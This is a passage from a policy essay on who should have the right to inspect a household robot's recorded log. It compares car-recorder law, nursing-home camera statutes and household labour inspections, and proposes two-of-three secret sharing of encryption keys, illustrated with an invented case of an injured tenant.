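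## Who should have the right to inspect the record?

Current laws give a robot's owner, a regulator or a court some access to its record, but often give none to the person the robot hurt. Closing that gap requires deciding who should have an audit right, a legal or contractual power to inspect a record or have it inspected. The owner, other residents, relatives, the provider, an insurer, a regulator, an accident investigator, a court and outside researchers all have a reasonable claim to this right, but most of them could also misuse what they found.

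Lawmakers have already made similar choices about crash recorders in cars, cameras in nursing homes and the inspection of households that employ domestic workers.

### The owner

The simplest rule would give the record to the robot's owner. Owners pay for the machine, and the record describes their home. Zhang argues on similar grounds that people have a right to the history of AI agents on their own computers.

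The US Congress chose owner control for cars. The Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *Driver Privacy Act of 2015* (2015), a report on the bill, estimated that 96 percent of new vehicles had a recorder, although no federal standard settled who owned the data. The bill gave ownership to the car's owner, or to the lessee of a leased car. Anyone else needs one of five grounds to retrieve the data:

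- A court or administrative authority authorizes it.
- The owner or lessee consents, perhaps by agreeing to a subscription that describes how the data will be used.
- The federal road-safety agency is investigating and discloses no personal details.
- Emergency medical staff need it.
- Researchers are studying traffic safety and disclose neither personal details nor the vehicle's identification number.

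The Act became law on December 4, 2015, according to JD Supra's *Vehicle Event Data Recorders*. It has no specific exception for insurers or carmakers, so they normally need the owner's consent or a court order.

The car rule works partly because a crash record reveals little. It covers a few seconds, and Amundsen Davis' *That Data is Mine* notes that the Act does not give access to audio or video. The Senate committee also expected the recorder to be separate from any equipment that drives the car. But a household robot's log would come from the same cameras and sensors the robot uses to move, and it could cover months of other people's lives.

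Ownership can also be hard to establish. The law firm Hirst Applegate points out that the Act calls for the consent of "an owner", who need not have owned the car when it crashed. A bill in the Maine Legislature, *An Act To Protect Drivers' Privacy by Clarifying Ownership of Data*, would have required every co-owner's consent. If a couple owned a robot together, an abusive partner could open the record alone under the federal wording, or keep it closed by refusing consent under the Maine wording.

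### When the account holder is the danger

*It's the Equivalent of Feeling Like You're in Jail* (Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues, 2023) examined partner abuse involving smart devices. The researchers interviewed three victims and 17 people who support victims, and heard about 39 cases. Five interviewees described abusers who used the activity logs of alarms, garage doors or lights to work out when a partner left the house and came back.

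An abuser with access can also erase the evidence. One victim's partner denied that he could use their Ring doorbell from his phone, but the victim found the phone in the doorbell's list of authorized devices. The doorbell kept a log of live viewing, but the victim realized that the partner could have deleted entries before anyone else saw them.

Having no log does not solve the problem either. People in the study complained that smart devices rarely show which user changed a setting. One victim was sure that her partner was harassing her through the thermostat but had no proof. She needed a record of his commands that he could not delete.

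Brown, Harkin and Tanczer (2024), in *Safeguarding the "Internet of Things" for Victim-Survivors of Domestic and Family Violence*, found the same imbalance when they tested 13 products in early 2020. Whoever held the main account could set up a device in ways that gave them power over its other users, and it was often unclear who had access. Abusers don't need to hack anything. Tanczer explains in ITPro's *How tech traps domestic abuse victims* that they can buy a device and set it up, which makes them its authenticated account holder.

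Neither study can show how common this is, but it does not look rare. Brodie reports in *Lessons from the Frontline* that referrals to the technology-abuse team at Refuge, a British charity, rose 78 percent in a year. That figure covers more than smart devices, and greater awareness may explain part of the increase.

Owners should be able to see what their robot did, but they should not be the only people who can. They also should not be able to delete the list of who gave the robot commands or opened its recordings.

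### Other residents and care workers

The robot may injure a spouse, lodger or visiting carer who has no user account. The best argument for giving these people access is that the record describes their bodies and voices. But access could also expose someone else's conversation recorded in the same few minutes.

Nursing-home camera laws deal with this conflict most directly, because two residents often share a bedroom. *Regulating Privacy in Public/Private Space* (Levy, Kilgour and Berridge, 2019) compared the rules in seven US states and found that all seven required a roommate's written consent. The National Center on Elder Abuse (NCEA, 2020) counted nine states with camera laws. Rhode Island's law took effect in January 2025, according to Hall Render's *Rhode Island Law Update* (2025).

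Under the Minnesota Legislature's *Electronic Monitoring in Certain Facilities*, a resident's roommate can forbid sound recording, have the camera turned off during dressing or a partner's visit, and withdraw consent at any time. If the roommate refuses to allow a camera at all, the facility must offer any other available shared room to the resident who wants the camera.

Under these laws, one resident's safety does not automatically override another's privacy. However, a robot moves between rooms, and a family cannot offer a husband who objects to being recorded another house. A veto could also protect a wrongdoer, such as a grandson who had used the robot to hurt his grandmother. A better rule for robots would let each resident block the recording of sound and pictures in agreed places, but not of the robot's movements and grip force.

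Minnesota's law also helps workers. If a nursing home wants to discipline an employee because of a recording, it must give the employee access to that evidence. Levy and colleagues report worries that working on camera would signal mistrust and make low-paid care jobs even harder to fill. A right to see the evidence does not remove that objection, but it stops an employer from relying on a clip the worker has never seen.

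### Relatives of someone with early dementia

In 2017 Mary Ann Papp, a 75-year-old nursing-home resident in Minnesota, developed a serious foot infection. Her daughter thought the staff were neglecting her and put a $199 camera in her room. Levy and colleagues report that, according to the family's complaint, staff unplugged the camera or turned it away while they cared for her. Her son-in-law bolted it to the furniture. The state health department sided with the family that May.

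The case shows that relatives want access because they may be the only people with both the time to look and a reason to care. An AARP official in Florida, quoted in ElderLawAnswers' *The Rise of 'Granny Cams' in Long-Term Care Facilities*, says cameras deter abuse and reveal ways to improve care. The state's long-term care industry opposed a camera bill, citing privacy, the difficulty of enforcing roommate agreements and uncertainty about whether staff could see the footage. Levy and colleagues found almost no research on whether such cameras work.

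They also found that most of the laws barely distinguish between residents and their relatives, although the two may want different things. A woman with early dementia may forget appointments but still understand what a camera does. She may not want her daughter to hear what she tells a friend, or to learn about a harmless fall and start looking at care homes.

Minnesota's current law, passed in 2019, protects her better. It requires her own written consent unless a medical professional finds that she cannot currently understand what monitoring involves. Even then, her representative must explain the device to her, tell her who might see the recordings and ask whether she wants the device. If she objects, in words or by a gesture, the representative cannot consent for her.

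A diagnosis alone is therefore not enough to give the daughter access. Under this rule, however, a confused resident might refuse a camera because the person hurting her urged her to. With a robot, a resident could reduce that risk by giving instructions while she still understands the choice. For example, she might let her daughter see every time the robot touched her, but allow sound or pictures to be opened only after an injury.

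### The provider and the insurer

The provider has the strongest practical claim to inspect the record. It knows what the robot's decision codes mean, can compare records from thousands of homes and can repair faults. It also has a financial reason to look before anyone complains, since a fault it catches early will injure fewer people.

After a complaint, the same entries become evidence against the company. A provider with sole control could delete them, release only the favorable ones or say it found nothing. Nursing homes face a similar conflict. They are legally responsible for protecting residents, but Levy and colleagues describe their incentive to report abuse internally as weak. The dispute over Stein-Erik Soelberg's chats with ChatGPT shows how much a family suing a company can depend on that company for evidence.

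The provider should have enough access to maintain the robot, but someone else should be able to open the same record without the provider's permission. The Driver Privacy Act is a useful model because it lets the agency running a federal safety investigation give the carmaker the vehicle's identification number. The company can then identify which of its cars is involved without controlling the inquiry.

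An insurer could be a useful check on the provider. It pays for injuries and handles claims about many companies' products, so it would want to know which robots are dangerous. But it might also search the record for signs of illness or a reason to refuse the claim. Neither the Driver Privacy Act nor Minnesota's camera law gives insurers access without consent, so they would have to argue for it themselves. A consent rule may not protect a family much if they cannot buy a policy without agreeing.

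### Regulators and the front door

A regulator can investigate when a resident is too frightened or confused to complain. The closest precedent is the inspection of private households that employ cleaners, nannies and carers. Article 17 of Convention 189, published in the International Labour Organization's *Decent Work for Domestic Workers* (2011), requires countries that ratify it to provide complaint procedures and develop labor inspection suited to domestic work. As far as national law allows, they must also specify when inspectors may enter a home, with due respect for privacy. The International Domestic Workers Federation (IDWF, 2023) calls on governments to include private households in inspections and recognize them as workplaces.

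Countries have answered the question of entry differently:

| Country | Whose permission an inspector needs | If that person refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland | The owner's | The inspector suggests meeting elsewhere, such as a hotel or a solicitor's office |
| Netherlands | The owner's | The inspector can get a written entry order, in about an hour on average |
| France | The occupants', when the workplace is someone's home | The inspector may not enter under the general right of access |

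Asking owners for permission to inspect their homes works fairly well in Ireland, where the European Labour Authority's *Inspections of private households as places of employment* (2021) estimates that owners grant 70 to 80 percent of requests. Only 22 percent of cases between 2011 and 2016 ended with inspectors finding no breach. However, inspectors identified employers from official records, so they probably missed households that hid the job. The Dutch figures come from the European Labour Authority's *Labour inspections in private households* (2025), which concerns building work in homes, and the French rule comes from French Business Law's *Article L8113-1 of the French Labour Code*.

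Article 17 treats privacy as a reason to set conditions on inspection, not to rule it out. A labor inspector has to visit each house in person, which limits how many homes the state can inspect. The comparison with robots fails because a regulator with remote access to their logs could examine 10,000 homes overnight without anyone noticing. The regulator should therefore need a specific reason to open a household's audio or images, and its routine checks should use only movement data from randomly chosen homes.

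### Investigators, courts and researchers

An independent accident investigator has technical skill and little reason to protect anyone. Webb, Jirotka and colleagues argue in *Human-robot relationships and the development of responsible social robots* that a robot's recorder improves safety only as part of a wider investigation. In *How to investigate when a robot causes an accident* (The Next Web, 2022), their fellow researcher Keri Grieman gives the example of a care robot that ignores a fallen person's call. A loud fan may have drowned out the call, or the robot may have misunderstood the person's speech, and somebody has to interpret the data to tell which.

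The main weakness is funding. Governments pay experts to investigate plane crashes, but they are unlikely to pay them to investigate every bruise. If the provider pays instead, it may choose investigators who rarely blame it.

A court can compel a company to open a record and lets both sides challenge what it means. But a lawsuit can take years, and a broad order may expose much that has nothing to do with the injury. In the United States, police might also be able to get the record without a warrant. Kaminski (2019), in *Robots in the Home*, asks whether people who let a robot into a room have also agreed to let it record, and to let in the companies it communicates with. Under the constitutional doctrine she describes, information shared with a company can lose its protection against warrantless searches. The Supreme Court narrowed that doctrine in 2018, but it remains uncertain how it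 would apply to a robot's recordings.

Outside researchers could find dangers that the provider never looked for. The Driver Privacy Act allows researchers to use vehicle data for traffic research, provided they identify nobody. That condition is harder to meet in a home, where movement data can reveal a resident's routine even without her name.

The table compares the nine parties. The ratings are judgments, not measurements.

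| Party | Motive to hide faults | Ability to interpret the data | Power to abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Low, unless the owner misused the robot | Low | High over the people at home |
| Other residents | Low, unless they misused it | Low | Moderate |
| Family or guardian | Low, unless they misused it | Low | High over a dependent relative |
| Provider | High | High | High, in many homes |
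| Insurer | Low, but it may blame the resident | Moderate | High over prices and claims |
| Regulator | Low, unless it approved the robot | Moderate | High |
| Independent investigator | Low, if the provider is not paying | High, with the provider's code list | Low, with a limited period |
| Court | Low | Low without experts | High, but the parties can appeal |
| Outside researchers | Low | High | Low, if the data identifies nobody |

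The independent investigator is the most suitable candidate but has no reason to be involved until something goes wrong, so someone less suitable has to keep the record until then.

### Dividing the right

The right to keep a record can be separate from the right to read it. One party can store the encrypted record while another holds the key, and a contract can state which events allow them to open it and for which period. If a relative holds the key, for example, the storage company cannot use the record to watch the residents, and the relative cannot delete it.

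The event that allows the keyholder to open the record might be a death, a doctor's report of an injury, a resident's complaint or a court order. Encryption can't verify that any of these happened, so the keyholder has to ask for evidence. The contract should also say who decides whether to open the record when the keyholder is the suspect.

The period opened to inspection should be as short as the facts allow. The daughter whose mother has a bruised forearm knows only that the injury happened between one and five. If the robot uses a new key every ten minutes, with separate keys for movement and for sound and pictures, an investigator could start with the 24 movement keys for that afternoon. If those records showed a hard grip at 2:33, the investigator could then ask for the key to the sound and pictures from 2:30 to 2:40.

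Normally, everyone at home should be told when someone opens the record. But telling an abuser could endanger the victim, and Stephenson and colleagues warn that attempts to stop abuse through devices can lead to more of it. Minnesota makes an exception for a similar problem in nursing homes. A resident who reasonably fears retaliation by the home can run a camera for up to 14 days without telling it, if she sends the consent form to a state ombudsman, an official who protects residents' interests. A frightened partner could likewise ask an ombudsman to open a robot's record before the account holder is told.

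### A key that needs two people

A single keyholder can still lose the key, misuse it or refuse to help. Secret sharing avoids this by splitting the key into pieces, called shares, and requiring a minimum number of them to recover it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the best-known method in 1979.

The two-of-three version relies on a fact about straight lines: two points determine a line, but one point does not. The key is the height at which the line starts, and each holder gets a different point on the line. Real keys are very large numbers, but the arithmetic also works with small ones. Suppose the key is 42 and the robot picks a random slope of 29. It calculates each share as follows, keeping only the remainder after division by 101:

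share *x* = (42 + 29*x*) mod 101

| Holder | *x* | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Resident | 1 | 71 |
| Provider | 2 | 100 |
| Ombudsman | 3 | 28 |

If the resident and the provider combine their shares, they subtract 71 from 100 to get the slope, 29. They then go back one step from the resident's share to get the key, 71 − 29 = 42.

The resident and the ombudsman can also recover it without the provider. Their points are two steps apart, and their values differ by 28 − 71 = −43. Adding 101 gives 58, and half of that is the slope, 29. Subtracting the slope from 71 gives 42 again.

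The ombudsman cannot learn anything about the key from this share alone. For each possible key from 0 to 100, exactly one slope would produce a share of 28, so every key remains equally likely.

Changing the key every ten minutes takes 4,320 keys over a 30-day month. If each share is 32 bytes, one holder's shares for the month total about 138 kilobytes, which any phone could store. Using one key for movement and another for sound and pictures would double that.

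Any two of the three holders can open the record. The resident and the ombudsman can do so when the provider refuses, the provider and the ombudsman if the resident has died, and the resident and the provider for an ordinary repair. The last pair is the riskiest, because a relative who controls the resident's phone might persuade the provider's customer service to cooperate. For sound and pictures, a stricter scheme could always require the ombudsman's share and one other.

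The robot has to erase the complete key after it creates the shares and finishes encrypting that period's data. The provider writes the robot's software and could secretly keep a copy of the key, so an outside expert should check the code. Secret sharing doesn't stop anyone from deleting the record, so a second copy of the record is still necessary.

### An injured tenant and a leased robot

In an invented case, an 81-year-old man rents a flat in a housing complex for older people. His landlord leases a robot to help the tenants. One morning he falls and breaks his wrist while a care worker is in the next room. He tells her that the robot knocked him over. She says he got up without waiting for her. The encrypted record would show that both are right, along with several things that someone would prefer to keep private:

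| Time | What the record contains | Who might want it closed |
|---|---|---|
| 9:50 | The tenant tells his lawyer that he wants to cut his son out of his will | The tenant |
| 10:31 | He calls for help to stand while the care worker is on the phone to her own doctor | The care worker |
| 10:36 | He stands up alone, and the robot reverses into his leg | The provider |
| All morning | The robot is running old software because the landlord postponed a safety update | The landlord |

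The precedents point to different people. The Driver Privacy Act's rule would give the record to the landlord, who leases the robot. According to FindLaw, New York's law on car recorders counts a lessee as the owner only if the lease was originally for more than three months. If the landlord had taken the robot on a two-month trial, a similar rule would leave the record with the leasing company. France's rule on household inspections would require the tenant's permission, because he lives there.

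| Who controls the record | What that party sees | What others are likely to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Everything, including the talk about the will | The robot's mistake, but perhaps not the postponed update |
| Provider | Everything | The unanswered call and the old software, which move the blame elsewhere |
| Son, as his father's representative | Everything, including his father's plan for the will | Whatever he chooses to share |
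| Tenant | Everything, including the care worker's medical call | Whatever he chooses to share, if someone can interpret it for him |
| Court | Whatever it orders the parties to produce, perhaps years later | Both sides see it, and possibly the public |
| Tenant and ombudsman, each with a share | Nothing until they combine their shares for an investigator | The investigator's report on the fall |

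Under the last arrangement, the tenant reports his injury and agrees to combine his share with the ombudsman's. The investigator opens the morning's movement data, which includes the software version, and finds the impact at 10:36. She then opens the sound and pictures from 10:30 to 10:40. She can report the collision, the postponed update and the unanswered call without hearing the conversation about the will.

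The reviewer hears part of the care worker's call to her doctor, although the worker never agreed to that. The reviewer needs to report only that the worker was on the phone. If the worker's employer wants to discipline her, a rule like Minnesota's would let her see the recording first. It might show that the robot's motor was loud when the tenant called out, but it could not show whether the worker heard him.

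The arrangement could fail after a more serious fall. If the tenant had died and nobody could unlock his phone, the ombudsman would need the provider's share, and the provider could refuse to open the record of its own robot's mistake. The tenant could prevent this by leaving a copy of his share with someone he trusts, who need not be his son.
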